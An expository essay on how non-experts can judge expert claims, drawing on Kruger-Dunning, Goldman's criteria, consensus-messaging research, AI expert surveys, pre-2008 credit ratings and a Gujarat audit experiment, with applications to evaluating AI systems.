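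Several weeks later, the psychologists brought back the 17 students in the bottom quarter and the 19 in the top quarter. Each student looked at five other students' tests, which covered the full range of ability, and estimated how many questions each person had answered correctly. The top quarter's estimates had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the bottom quarter. Over the five tests, students in the top quarter were off by a total of 9.2 questions on average, and those in the bottom quarter by 17.4.

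All the students then looked at their own tests again and re-estimated how they had done. The top quarter had underestimated their rank, and they now raised their estimates. The bottom quarter had now seen many better answers than their own, but they did not lower their estimates. Their estimates rose, though not by a statistically significant amount.

Critics have disputed the wider claim that unskilled people greatly overrate themselves. Self-estimates correlate only weakly with real scores, so people at the bottom will tend to guess too high and people at the top too low, whatever their insight. Kruger and Dunning accepted that this effect, known as regression to the mean, was inevitable, but argued that it could not explain why the bottom quarter's errors were nearly four times as large as the top quarter's. An article in Scientific American criticizes the use of percentiles. The average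 member of the bottom quarter beats only 12.5% of people, so a guess of 62% is off by 49.5 points. The error looks smaller when people estimate their actual scores. In the grammar test, the bottom quarter thought they had answered 12.9 questions correctly, when they had answered 9.2.

These criticisms barely affect the marking experiment, because it compared students' marks with other people's real scores. But the experiment was limited by its small groups and by its use of a subject with an answer key. It also cannot separate the effect of the judge's skill from the effect of judging someone better or worse, because the bottom quarter were mostly marking people better than themselves and the top quarter were mostly marking people worse. The correlation of 0.37 is well above zero, so the weak students could partly tell good tests from bad ones.

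In a direct test of upward judgment, less skilled people would rank more skilled people whose true order is known. Club players could rank chess masters from games with the names removed, and their rankings could be checked against the masters' ratings. Junior doctors could rank consultants by their reasoning about old cases, and amateur forecasters could rank professionals by their explanations before anyone knew the outcomes. The grammar experiment only approximates this kind of test, and its numbers should not be used as error rates for a regulator judging an AI system.

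Kruger and Dunning also found that training can improve a judge quickly. They gave 140 students ten logic problems, then gave half the students about ten minutes of instruction. Among students who had scored in the bottom quarter, those who received the training could correctly tell whether they had solved a problem in an average of 9.3 cases out of 10, compared with 3.5 for those who didn't. But the training worked by teaching students to solve the problems, so nobody can train a judge this way for problems that no human can solve.

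### What an expert's arguments can tell a novice

A novice who cannot assess an answer may still find evidence about the person who gave it. Goldman lists five kinds:

- the arguments that experts give for their own views and against their rivals' views
- agreement from other experts
- assessments by meta-experts, including credentials
- signs of interests and biases
- track records

Thomas and Buckmaster recommend a similar list to policy makers, and think its items are more reliable when used together. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposed her own criteria in 2011. Levy (2024) reports in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that these include a hierarchy of credentials, which rises from an undergraduate degree through a master's and a doctorate to active research, and then to major grants and awards. Anderson thinks citizens can easily look up someone's credentials.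 Her criteria also include what she calls epistemic responsibility, part of which is the ability to answer rivals' objections.

Arguments deserve the closest attention here because an AI system can produce them in any quantity. A novice can use an argument only if he sees it, and often he sees just the conclusion, or a newspaper's summary of a defence published in full in a specialist journal.

If he does hear the arguments, they can justify a belief directly or indirectly. He is directly justified when he believes the conclusion because he has good reason to believe the premises and to think they support it. Goldman considers this difficult for a novice. Many of the premises are esoteric, and even if he grants them all, he will struggle to judge how strongly they support the conclusion. He also won't know most of the objections another expert would raise.

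In indirect justification, the novice looks at how the experts argue. Suppose that whenever the second expert offers evidence, the first produces an apparent rebuttal, but the second never answers the first expert's evidence. The novice cannot tell whether the rebuttals are sound, but he can infer that the best explanation for the pattern is that the first expert knows more or reasons better. He then infers that the first expert is more likely to be right about this question. Goldman calls the pattern dialectical superiority and says that he means more than skill in debate.

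Both inferences can fail. An expert may win the exchange because she prepared for it, and the more knowledgeable of two experts may still be wrong this time.

Polish is particularly dangerous because it can be mistaken for dialectical superiority. Quick, smooth answers may show that an expert has already considered an objection, but Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give the same impression. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's observation that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it, as they did in the days of the sophists and still do in adversarial courts. In *Psychological insights for judging expertise and implications for adversarial legal contexts*, Martire, Neal and colleagues similarly describe a disconnect between what psychologists know about expertise and how people evaluate it in practice.

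A sign of expertise is useful only if experts show it more often than impostors do. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of real experts and 20% of impostors can answer every objection in a debate. Doing so is then four times as common among experts. If coaching raises the impostors' figure to 70%, it is only 1.14 times as common, and a novice learns almost nothing from it. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine any real expert who is not also a skilled debater, in which case the sign would be more common among impostors than experts. Language models can easily write a fluent reply to almost any objection, so fluency is almost no evidence that a model is right.

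A novice can more reliably judge the parts of an expert's argument that he can check himself. For example, if the expert cites a report for a finding it doesn't contain, the novice can catch the error without any expertise.

### Does it take an expert to use these criteria?

Levy accepts that reliable experts tend to meet the criteria of Goldman and Anderson. He objects that novices cannot apply these criteria in lasting disputes, where they need them most, because doing so takes expertise.

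Credentials don't settle whom a layperson should trust. People who denied the dangers of smoking or the reality of climate change had allies with excellent credentials, including Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Interests are hard to weigh because both sides have them. Climate scientists depend on grants and care about prestige, as their opponents point out. The tobacco industry paid for research into real but rare causes of lung cancer, and Levy thinks it takes expertise to see why this money corrupted research in a way that government health funding did not. Asking a meta-expert restarts the regress, because the layperson must then judge the meta-expert. Grundmann similarly describes meta-expertise as expertise in one very specific domain.

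Levy compares the novice to an epistemic trespasser, an expert who decides questions in somebody else's field by his own assessment. Philosophers generally regard trespassers as unreliable. A novice who chooses between two disagreeing experts is also deciding a question outside his competence, and he has less training than the trespasser. Trespassers can also be hard to recognise. Another philosopher classes William Happer, a physicist who denies that humans are causing climate change, as a trespasser. But climate science draws heavily on physics, so a novice can't tell whether Happer is trespassing just by learning that he is a physicist. The visiting referee whom the Physics World reviewer preferred might be a trespasser too.

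Levy argues that people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the well-known universities will trust the experts they employ, but someone who trusts unreliable institutions will follow the same steps and end up trusting unreliable experts, however carefully he checks their credentials. Levy would therefore put less effort into advising novices and more into making the signs of expertise harder to fake, much as societies developed trade associations and regulation to protect buyers from dishonest strangers.

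The best reply, which appears in one of Levy's footnotes, is that choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than finding one. The judge can build on whatever the experts agree about and use their agreement to work out which issues matter. How much this helps will vary. Checking a crossword solution is much easier than finding one, but assessing a long argument that an AI model is safe may take nearly as much knowledge as writing it.

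Levy also draws his examples from lasting disputes, which are unusual cases. He remarks that if a criterion were useful in a dispute, people would already have used it and the dispute would have ended. The disputes that last are therefore those in which the criteria have failed, and we can learn little from them about how often the criteria succeed elsewhere. Many choices in a chain of delegated judgment are more ordinary, such as which of three laboratories to hire. A reviewer of Levy's paper suggested that novices could also check who trained whom and who cites whom, looking for long-standing connections between generations of researchers. Levy agreed that this would expose cranks, but doubted that it would expose sophisticated imitators.

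He seems right about disputes in which one side can pay for a convincing imitation of expertise. A developer with billions of dollars at stake in a model's approval could afford one.

### Deciding whether a judge can assess a source

Anyone building a chain can test a judge before relying on his verdicts. The following procedure measures his ability, whatever his qualifications.

1. Write down what the judge has to decide. He may be able to tell whether an institution is honest without being able to tell whether its answer is correct.
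2. Ask what evidence he will use. If he will rely on credentials or reputation, he can vouch for the source but he cannot check its answer. Find out why he trusts the people who awarded the credentials.
3. If he will examine the answer itself, collect questions whose answers you know and he does not. Take the responses from sources that exceed him by about as much as the source he will have to judge. If you can't find any, test him with several smaller capability gaps and see how quickly his accuracy falls. His performance at the full gap will then be a guess.
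4. Give him right and wrong answers that are equally well written. Have skilled people or AI models argue for the wrong ones, and include some that match what he already believes.
5. Calculate his discriminating power. Suppose he sees 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and passes 40 of the right ones and 25 of the wrong ones. His measured power is 0.30, but with so few answers the true figure could easily be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.48.
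6. If you cannot distinguish his power from zero, do not use him to judge this source. Give him a narrower question that he can check, train him and repeat the test with new questions, or find another judge.

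## Using expert consensus as the public's link

Few members of the public will ever test a judge like this. On technical questions they usually go by what they believe most experts think, and much of that belief comes from the news. *How to think about journalism in a world of experts* (Time, 2025) cites a 2013 study of nine countries in which experts made up 26% of the sources in online news, 19% in print and 10% on television. Time, a Norwegian science journalist, says that quoting an expert often takes the place of checking the claim. A reader who sees the same opinion in five articles may conclude that experts agree, even if all five reporters spoke to the same professor.

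Psychologists have measured how much people's beliefs about expert agreement influence them, but the influence these beliefs should have depends on how the experts came to agree.

### The gateway belief model

The best-known account is the gateway belief model, which comes from research on climate change. It holds that people who learn that scientists agree become more likely to believe that climate change is happening and that humans cause it, and they worry about it more. These changes then increase their support for action. The model is named for perceived consensus, the "gateway" to the other changes.

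van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, tested the model on 1,104 Americans. Ten groups read some version of the statement that "97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening". An eleventh group, the control, read unrelated news. Everyone answered the same questions before and after, on scales from 0 to 100.

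The statement raised people's estimates of the consensus by 12.8 points more than the control material did. Each extra point was associated with a rise of 0.12 points in the belief that climate change is happening, 0.15 in the belief that humans cause it, and 0.07 in worry. Each extra point of worry was associated with a rise of 0.19 points in support for action. Multiplying the coefficients along every path in the model gives a total increase in support of only about half a point for the 12.8-point rise in perceived consensus.

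### Kahan's objections and the replies

In 2017 the law professor Dan Kahan, in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, reanalysed the data. The published averages for beliefs, worry and support had combined the people who read the message with those who did not. When Kahan separated the groups, he found that support for action had risen by 2.1 points more among those who read the message, and belief in climate change by 2.5 points more, but neither difference was statistically significant. The differences for belief in human causation (3.9 points) and worry (2.8) were significant but small.

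Kahan also objected to the statistical model, which estimated the message's effect only on perceived consensus and relied on correlations across the whole sample for the remaining steps. This was a serious complaint because the experiment was supposed to improve on correlational surveys. He added that people who have just read "97%" may simply repeat it when a researcher asks for the percentage. Nearly a third of those who read the message answered exactly 97.

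van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, replied that a message can work through an intermediate belief even when its overall effect is too small to detect. They also pointed out that the control group had only 115 people, against 989 who read a message, which made the comparisons imprecise. To settle the matter they repeated the experiment with 6,301 Americans in two equal groups, and hid the climate questions among others about the Apple Watch and drunk-driving laws. The full account, by van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019), in *The Gateway Belief Model*, reports a significant effect on every outcome, including support for action.

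Kahan had already objected that a large enough sample will make a trivial difference statistically significant, so the size of the effects matters more. The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between the groups divided by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small. The 2019 paper divided by the spread in how much people changed, which is narrower than the spread in their answers. The middle column shows the same shifts divided by the spread in the answers, which makes them easier to compare with the results in the last column, from *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024).

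| Outcome | US, 2019, as published | US, 2019, recalculated | 27 countries, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Climate change is happening | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Humans cause it | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Support for action | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

For the 27-country experiment, the researchers recruited 10,527 participants online without trying to represent each population. The national samples ranged from 9 people in Lebanon to 634 in Germany, and 68% of participants had a degree. Before reading any message, participants put the consensus at 85% on average, which left limited room for correction. The researchers found that the first message had no reliable effect on support for action. A second message, which added that 88% of experts consider climate change a crisis, did no better at changing people's own beliefs, worry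 or support.

When recalculated, the results of the two experiments agree closely on everything except perceived consensus. People readily correct their idea of what scientists think, but change their own beliefs only slightly and their support for action hardly at all. Van der Linden and colleagues were right that the message affects some personal beliefs, and Kahan was right that the effects are small. The order of the steps is still uncertain because experimenters can randomly assign the message, but not how much each reader's estimate of the consensus rises. Readers who raise their estimates most may simply be more willing to believe scientists in general.

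Later work has weakened the objection that people just repeat the number. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* reports that the message still corrects misperceptions even if every answer near 97% is repetition. People who answered 97% also changed their beliefs slightly more than those who gave other figures. It is less clear how long the changes last. Kahan cites an experiment by Deryugina and Shurchkov in which people's belief that humans cause climate change had returned to about its old level after six months.

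Some researchers feared that the message would harden opposition among conservatives. Kahan cites two experiments that found such hardening in some groups, but van der Linden and colleagues reply that a larger replication of one of them did not. In the 27-country experiment, right-leaning people and those with less trust in climate scientists corrected their estimates more than others did, probably because they started further from the true figure.

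False claims about expert agreement can work through the same process. PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model* describes a 2025 study in which misinformation lowered people's estimates of the consensus, which in turn lowered their belief in climate change. Laypeople who rely on a consensus therefore need some way to tell whether it is real or manufactured.

### When does another expert add evidence?

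Even an accurate count of experts can mislead. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If the guru has a thousand followers, a thousand and one people agree, but only one of them has thought about the question.

Goldman uses Bayes' rule to work out what each additional expert is worth. Suppose expert X endorses a claim, H, and expert Y then agrees. The likelihood ratio for the two endorsements together is

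[P(X endorses H | H is true) / P(X endorses H | H is false)] × [P(Y endorses H | X does, H is true) / P(Y endorses H | X does, H is false)].

Y's agreement strengthens the case only if the bracket for Y is greater than 1, meaning that Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. A blind follower always agrees, so his bracket is 1/1. Someone who agrees with X 80% of the time, whether or not X is right, has a bracket of 0.8/0.8, which is also 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

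In an invented example, a leading researcher endorses 75% of true claims and 25% of false ones, so her endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 3. A reader who thought a claim was 50% likely to be true should be 75% confident after she endorses it. Ten followers then sign a letter supporting her. All ten would have signed whatever she had said, so the ratio is still 3 and his confidence should stay at 75%. If he mistook the eleven signatories for independent experts, he would calculate a ratio of 3^11, or 177,147, and become almost certain. Checking the followers' past records would not correct him, because they have been right exactly as often as their leader.

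Suppose that instead of ten followers she has one critic, who reads her argument and looks for objections. The critic agrees with her 95% of the time when she is right and 60% of the time when she is wrong. His agreement multiplies the ratio by 1.58 and raises the reader's confidence to 83%. Agreement from a researcher who is as accurate as the leader and has never heard of her would instead raise it to 90%.

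A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. If three independent researchers, each as accurate as the leader, reject the claim that she and her ten followers endorse, the odds are 27 to 3 against it. The reader should give the claim a 10% chance, although experts favour it by eleven to three. Goldman similarly would not advise a novice to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he thinks creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions than the scientists do.

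Goldman describes two ways for Y to be at least partly independent of X. Y may reach the conclusion without X, for instance by running a separate experiment. Or Y may start from X's reasons, look for flaws that X never considered, and agree only after answering them. Goldman thinks a novice can often presume some independence among scientists, because they criticise one another's work. The philosopher John Pollock went further and suggested treating experts as independent unless there is evidence that they aren't. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person. His caution seems right for AI, where many researchers read the same papers and have worked for the same few companies.

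The climate consensus meets this standard well, because many groups have studied the question with different instruments and data and have tried to find faults in one another's results. The message in the experiments mentioned none of this, so a reader could not have distinguished the consensus from a count of followers.

### What AI researchers think

Nobody can give the public a figure like 97% for the risks of AI. In late 2023, a widely quoted survey polled researchers who had published at leading AI venues. According to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, about 68% of them thought good outcomes from advanced AI more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists, or about a third of everyone who answered, gave a catastrophic outcome at least a 5% chance. A newspaper could accurately report that most AI researchers are optimistic, or that many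 of the optimists see a serious risk of catastrophe. When other researchers asked AI scientists what worried them most, only 3% named an existential risk, though someone can consider a catastrophe possible and still worry more about something else.

Wording affects timelines just as much. The researchers in the 2023 survey gave 2047 as the date for human-level AI, with a 10% chance by 2027, but did not expect the full automation of all occupations until 2116. Much of this 69-year gap must come from asking about occupations instead of tasks. PYMNTS attributes it to a lag between technical possibility and social adoption, but both questions were about when machines could do the work, and respondents were told to ignore adoption.

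Newer forecasts come from smaller, selected groups. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy who make forecasts every month. The organisers chose the members, so the results show what these experts expect, not what the whole field expects. The median member expected that by 2030 AI would assist with 18% of US working hours and use 7% of US electricity.

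Expectations vary widely around medians like these. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the average panel member gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI could outperform any human software engineer and compress years of research into days or weeks, and a 28% chance to a "slow" scenario, in which AI remains a useful assistant.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a later round of forecasts of when an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, said 2028, and the public said 2037. In November 2026 the evaluator METR, whose benchmark the question used, reported that publicly available models can complete half of its newer tasks at lengths of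 up to 27 hours, and that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. Half is an easier standard than 80%, but even the superforecasters' date may be too late.

A panel of 339 also provides less information than 339 independent forecasters would. If forecasters' errors have an average correlation of r, the average of n forecasts is about as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. If r is 0.1, the low end of the range typical of people, the panel would be worth about ten independent forecasters. If r is 0.3, the high end, it would be worth only about three. Adding members would barely help, because the equivalent number of independent forecasters can never exceed 1/r.

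### What the public expects, and what it hears from experts

The public expects slower progress and more personal harm from AI than experts do. The table's figures on benefit and harm come from a Pew Research Center survey that Robeco's *Mixture of experts* cites.

| Question | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US working hours that AI will assist by 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| Year AI will succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2037 |
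| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Expect AI to harm them personally | 15% | 43% |

These surveys compare what each group thinks, but the gateway model requires measuring what the public believes experts think. A person who expects AI to harm her may know that most experts are more hopeful. She may also have good reasons to disagree about her own prospects, since understanding neural networks does little to help an AI researcher predict what will happen to a call-centre worker.

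*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) tests the gateway model on AI in two preregistered experiments. Messages about a scientific consensus led people to perceive more agreement among scientists, which led to more favourable beliefs and more hope, and these in turn increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness of it. The path through beliefs was stronger among people who doubted that scientists could work together effectively, and the path through hope was stronger among those who were confident they could. Because these effects are indirect, Kahan's question about the size of the overall change applies here too. The messages concerned beneficial uses of AI, and people might respond differently to a consensus about danger.

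In another experiment, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts about when AI might automate their jobs. According to ScienceBlog, they surveyed 2,440 US adults in March 2024. Participants read that transformative AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, except for a control group that read no forecast. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that all three forecasts made people more aware of the risk of automation, but only the 2060 forecast significantly increased their worry about losing jobs. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the distant date more credible. If so, participants were judging the forecasts by their own sense of what was plausible, which is a poor guide when a technology is changing quickly. The experiment varied the date but not the degree of agreement behind it, so it doesn't show whether a strong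 expert consensus would make an early date more believable.

### How to read a consensus claim

Suppose a headline says that most AI experts consider a new kind of model safe. A reader can assess the claim in four steps.

1. **Find out whom the researchers counted.** Check how they chose the experts and how many replied. If they invited 1,000 people, 200 answered and 120 of those agreed, the headline may say "60% of experts". The true share among those invited could be anywhere from 12% to 92%, because nobody knows what the other 800 think. Check also that the experts' field covers the question. Someone who trains language models may know little about biological weapons.
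2. **Read the exact question and the full range of answers.** "Safe" may mean that disaster is unlikely, or that the benefits exceed the risks. Look for the share of experts who gave each answer as well as the median. If half of them put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and half put it at 20%, they do not agree, even if every one of them ticked "probably safe".
3. **Count separate investigations before counting experts.** Ask who tested the model, who examined those tests critically, and who only read the summary. If 300 experts rely on one evaluator's report, start with the weight of that report and add to it only for people who tried to find errors in it. When nobody will say how the experts reached their views, treat the consensus as one expert's opinion. Several AI models that agree need the same scrutiny, because they may have shared errors.
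4. **Ask whether the experts could have checked the answer.** An evaluator can count how many dangerous requests a model refused last week. Nobody can yet observe whether human-level AI will arrive by 2047, so agreement about it is a shared forecast. In that case, look at how the same people did on questions with earlier deadlines. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted that by the end of the year the best model would reach 80% success on software tasks of up to 3.4 hours. The public's median was 3 hours. Anyone will be able to compare both figures with METR's results in January 2027.

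## Who pays the evaluator: credit ratings before 2008

Experts who have each investigated a question may still gain from a particular answer. Goldman lists interests and biases among his five kinds of evidence about an expert, and a layperson can often find signs of them without technical knowledge by asking who pays the expert. He warns that an interest can distort a sincere opinion as well as motivate a lie, and that outsiders will struggle to notice a bias that a whole field shares.

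Credit rating agencies shared a bias of this kind. A credit rating grades how likely a debt is to be repaid, from AAA for the safest debts down to C for those closest to default. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominated the business, and all three charged the issuer, the company selling the debt. Knowing who paid the agencies therefore didn't help an investor decide which one to believe.

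### From the investor to the mortgage

The agencies had graded ordinary bonds for about a century, and in the 2000s they also graded huge numbers of structured securities. To make these, a bank pools many loans and sells claims on the pool's payments, called tranches. The junior tranche takes the first losses. The senior tranche loses money only once the tranches below it are worthless, so it can be much safer than the loans. A pool of home loans produces mortgage-backed securities. A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, divides up a pool of bonds, loans or tranches of other securities in the same way. Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage-backed securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a staff report for the official US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

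Investors trusted that AAA meant the same for these securities as for corporate bonds. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that major firms and investors "blindly relied" on the agencies. Citigroup's chief executive told the commission that even a very large holding of highly rated mortgage securities would not have caught his attention. Bank regulators relied on the same ratings to decide how much capital a bank must hold against losses.

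The agencies trusted their models, which needed estimates of how often the loans would default, how much money lenders would recover, and how often loans would default together. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009) point out in *The Economics of Structured Finance* that lending to people with poor credit, known as subprime lending, had grown so recently that there was little history to estimate from.

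The agencies also trusted what others told them about the loans. Griffin and Tang's *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2009), a draft of a paper published in 2012, reports that the pool was often incomplete when an agency rated it, so analysts worked from its expected contents. Many borrowers had provided little or no proof of income. The firms that bought and packaged the loans could have checked them, but the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that they ignored their own due diligence. The original lender had the best evidence about the borrower but often sold the loan.

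### Shopping for a grade

Banks usually needed particular grades before they could sell a CDO. Griffin and Tang describe how they got them. The agencies gave banks free access to their rating software, so a bank could predict a deal's grade and adjust the deal before asking for a rating. If the agency's analysts still disagreed, the bank could pay a small fee to break the contract and go to a competitor. The agencies had a lot of business to lose. In 2006 Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from structured securities and 32% from corporate bonds.

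Shopping around for ratings makes them less informative even if every agency is honest. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of three agencies passes 95% of safe securities and 10% of unsafe ones, and that their errors are independent. A bank asks them one after another until one passes its security. An unsafe security will pass with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, and a safe one almost certainly will. The gap between the two pass rates falls from 85 to 73 percentage points, though no agency has lowered its standards. Investors learn less from a pass because they don't see any refusals that came before it.

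Agencies can also lower their standards to keep a client, which *Rating Shopping or Catering?* calls catering. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them, although investors had paid extra for the second rating. Shopping alone should have produced the opposite pattern, since a missing rating may mean that an agency refused to give AAA. The two agencies disagreed considerably about how likely the loans were to default together, yet they typically gave AAA to the same share of a deal. An agency would adjust its own result upward if its competitor had made more lenient assumptions. The second rating was therefore partly a response to the first, and by Goldman's rule for counting experts it deserved less weight than an independent opinion.

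Regulation gave some buyers a need for high ratings whether or not they trusted them. Some investors could buy only highly rated securities. Under the international Basel rules, a bank needed half as much capital for a AAA security as for other investment-grade securities (BBB− or higher), so it could profit from a AAA rating that it doubted. An evaluator that makes serious mistakes would normally lose customers, but these rules sustained demand for ratings.

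### Two bonds

Coval and colleagues use two bonds to show how a risky pool can produce a safe security. Each bond has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. A bank pools them and sells two claims of $1 each. The junior claim pays only if both bonds pay, while the senior claim pays unless both default.

If the defaults are independent, the senior claim fails with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and the junior claim with probability 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If the bonds always default together, the senior claim fails 10% of the time, so it is no safer than either bond alone.

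Between these extremes, the senior claim fails with probability

p² + ρ × p(1 − p),

where p is each bond's chance of default and ρ is the correlation between the defaults. This is the formula that Gorbett and colleagues use for two AI checkers that accept the same false claim. A correlation of only 0.2 raises the risk from 1% to 2.8%. An analyst could know the risk of each bond exactly and still be wrong about the senior claim by a factor of ten.

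The agencies did not need to estimate ρ, the correlation between defaults, when they graded companies one at a time. The estimate was essential for mortgages, because a fall in house prices hurts many borrowers at once, and banks had often pooled loans from the same regions and years.

### Ratings built on ratings

Tranches below AAA could be hard to sell, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that CDOs created a new source of demand for them. In the two-bond example, a bank could take the junior claim, with its 19% risk, from each of two separate pairs of bonds and pool the two claims. If all the defaults are independent, the new senior claim fails with probability 0.19², or 3.6%. The bank has turned the riskiest parts of two pools into something apparently safer than any of the original bonds. But the 3.6% assumes independence between the pairs as well as within them. If the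 two junior claims always fail together, the new senior claim fails with probability 19%.

To see how errors grow, Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, in which each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years. They split each pool into three tranches, then combined the 40 middle tranches into a second-generation CDO and split that too. On these assumptions, the middle tranche of the second-generation CDO earned a AAA grade. They then asked what would happen if the true default rate were higher:

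- At 7.5%, the bonds' own grade would slip only within the BB range, but the AAA tranche would fall to the BBB range.
- At 10%, the first-generation middle tranches would lose 8% of their expected payoff. The AAA tranche made from them would lose 50% and drop off the rating scale.

In the relaying chains described earlier, a party passes on the errors it receives and adds some of its own. Here the second stage magnified the errors of the first, because it combined many ratings and assumed they would not all be wrong together. CDOs with this design, built from other structured securities, rose from 2.6% of the total in 1998 to 55% in 2006.

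### The downgrades

When house prices fell, mortgages defaulted in large numbers and the agencies revised their grades. According to a statement from a Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission hearing, quoted in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*, Moody's gave AAA grades in 2006 to 9,029 mortgage-backed securities worth $869 billion. That was more than 30 securities every working day, and 83% later lost the grade.

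CDOs built from mortgages and other consumer loans did badly too. In 2007 alone, Moody's downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in these CDOs, and 14% of those it had first rated AAA. Of the 30 such tranches that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007 with AAA ratings, 27 fell to "junk" (below BBB−). A downgrade is a revised forecast, not a loss, but market prices show that investors expected heavy losses. By August 2008, an index of BBB-rated mortgage securities issued in early 2007 stood at about 5 cents on the dollar.

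### Bad incentives or honest error?

There is good evidence that the agencies made honest mistakes. In March 2007 an investment firm, First Pacific Advisors, asked Fitch what drove its model for subprime securities. Fitch said that the model relied on borrowers' credit scores and on house prices continuing to rise. It added that if prices fell by 1% to 2% a year for an extended period, the model would break down completely and the damage might reach AA or AAA tranches. A firm hiding a fraud would be unlikely to say this on a call with investors. Other investors could have asked the same question, since it required no expertise in modelling.

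Moody's admitted in 2008 that a software bug had led it to give AAA grades to billions of dollars of securities. Nicolas Weill, who ran the company's monitoring of mortgage securities in 2007, testified that Moody's believed early that year that the ones it had rated had sufficient protection (Weill 2010, *Testimony of Nicolas Weill*). Banks were left with hundreds of billions of dollars of low-quality assets when the market collapsed.

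The agencies' defenders can also argue that issuer payment alone does not ruin ratings, since issuers also paid for corporate bond ratings, which had a good record. In Fitch's historical data, 0.19% of AAA corporate bonds defaulted within ten years, compared with 3.74% of BBB bonds and 27.67% of B bonds. In 2005 a committee at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, concluded that conflicts of interest were unlikely to be materially worse in structured finance than in corporate bonds, and that agencies would protect their reputations in both markets.

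This defence rules out simple bribery as the explanation, but it also helps explain the failure, because investors trusted the agencies' ratings of a new product on the strength of their good record. The agencies had earned that record by judging one company at a time, where small errors matter little, not by estimating how often thousands of mortgages would fail together. A bank could also rearrange a CDO in an afternoon to suit the rating software, whereas a company can't change itself that quickly.

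Other evidence points to the incentives. Griffin and Tang (2012) compared the grades of 916 CDOs with the output of the rating agency's own model. The agency often gave AAA to more of a CDO than the model supported. In the 2009 draft, the average addition was 12.1 percentage points, and 84% of the adjustments went upward. In the fifth of CDOs where the model supported the least AAA, the model's figure was 42.6% of the deal and the agency's was 69.4%. The experience of the CDO's managers and features such as insurance did not explain these additions. CDOs with larger additions later suffered worse downgrades, which suggests that the additions did not reflect knowledge missing from the model.

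*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) mentions two comparisons that support the same conclusion. Inside one agency, the team that monitored existing CDOs judged them more accurately than the team that rated new ones and dealt with clients. For corporate ratings, Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of a company differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake, so the conflict of interest affected even corporate ratings.

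A Senate investigation released documents showing that Moody's and S&P had failed to act on internal warnings about the mortgage market (Insurance Journal, 2011). One analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". But embarrassing emails like this were rare among the more than two million that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined.

An extra 12 points of AAA can't account for the loss of 83% of AAA grades, so the mistaken models probably explain most of the failure's size. The incentives help explain why the agency's departures from its model mostly favoured the client, and why no agency had much reason to look for the mistakes. Fixing only one of these problems would not have been enough. Changing the payment terms would not by itself have shown analysts what happens to subprime loans when house prices fall, and an agency with a better model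 could still have lost the business to one with a worse model.

### Changing who pays: an experiment in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues directly tested a change of incentives in pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year and sent readings to the regulator. The rules looked strict because auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports.

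But the plants chose and paid the auditors. The plants reported paying them about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues inferred that auditors often skipped some readings.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly selected about half for a new system with four parts:

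- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely they matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

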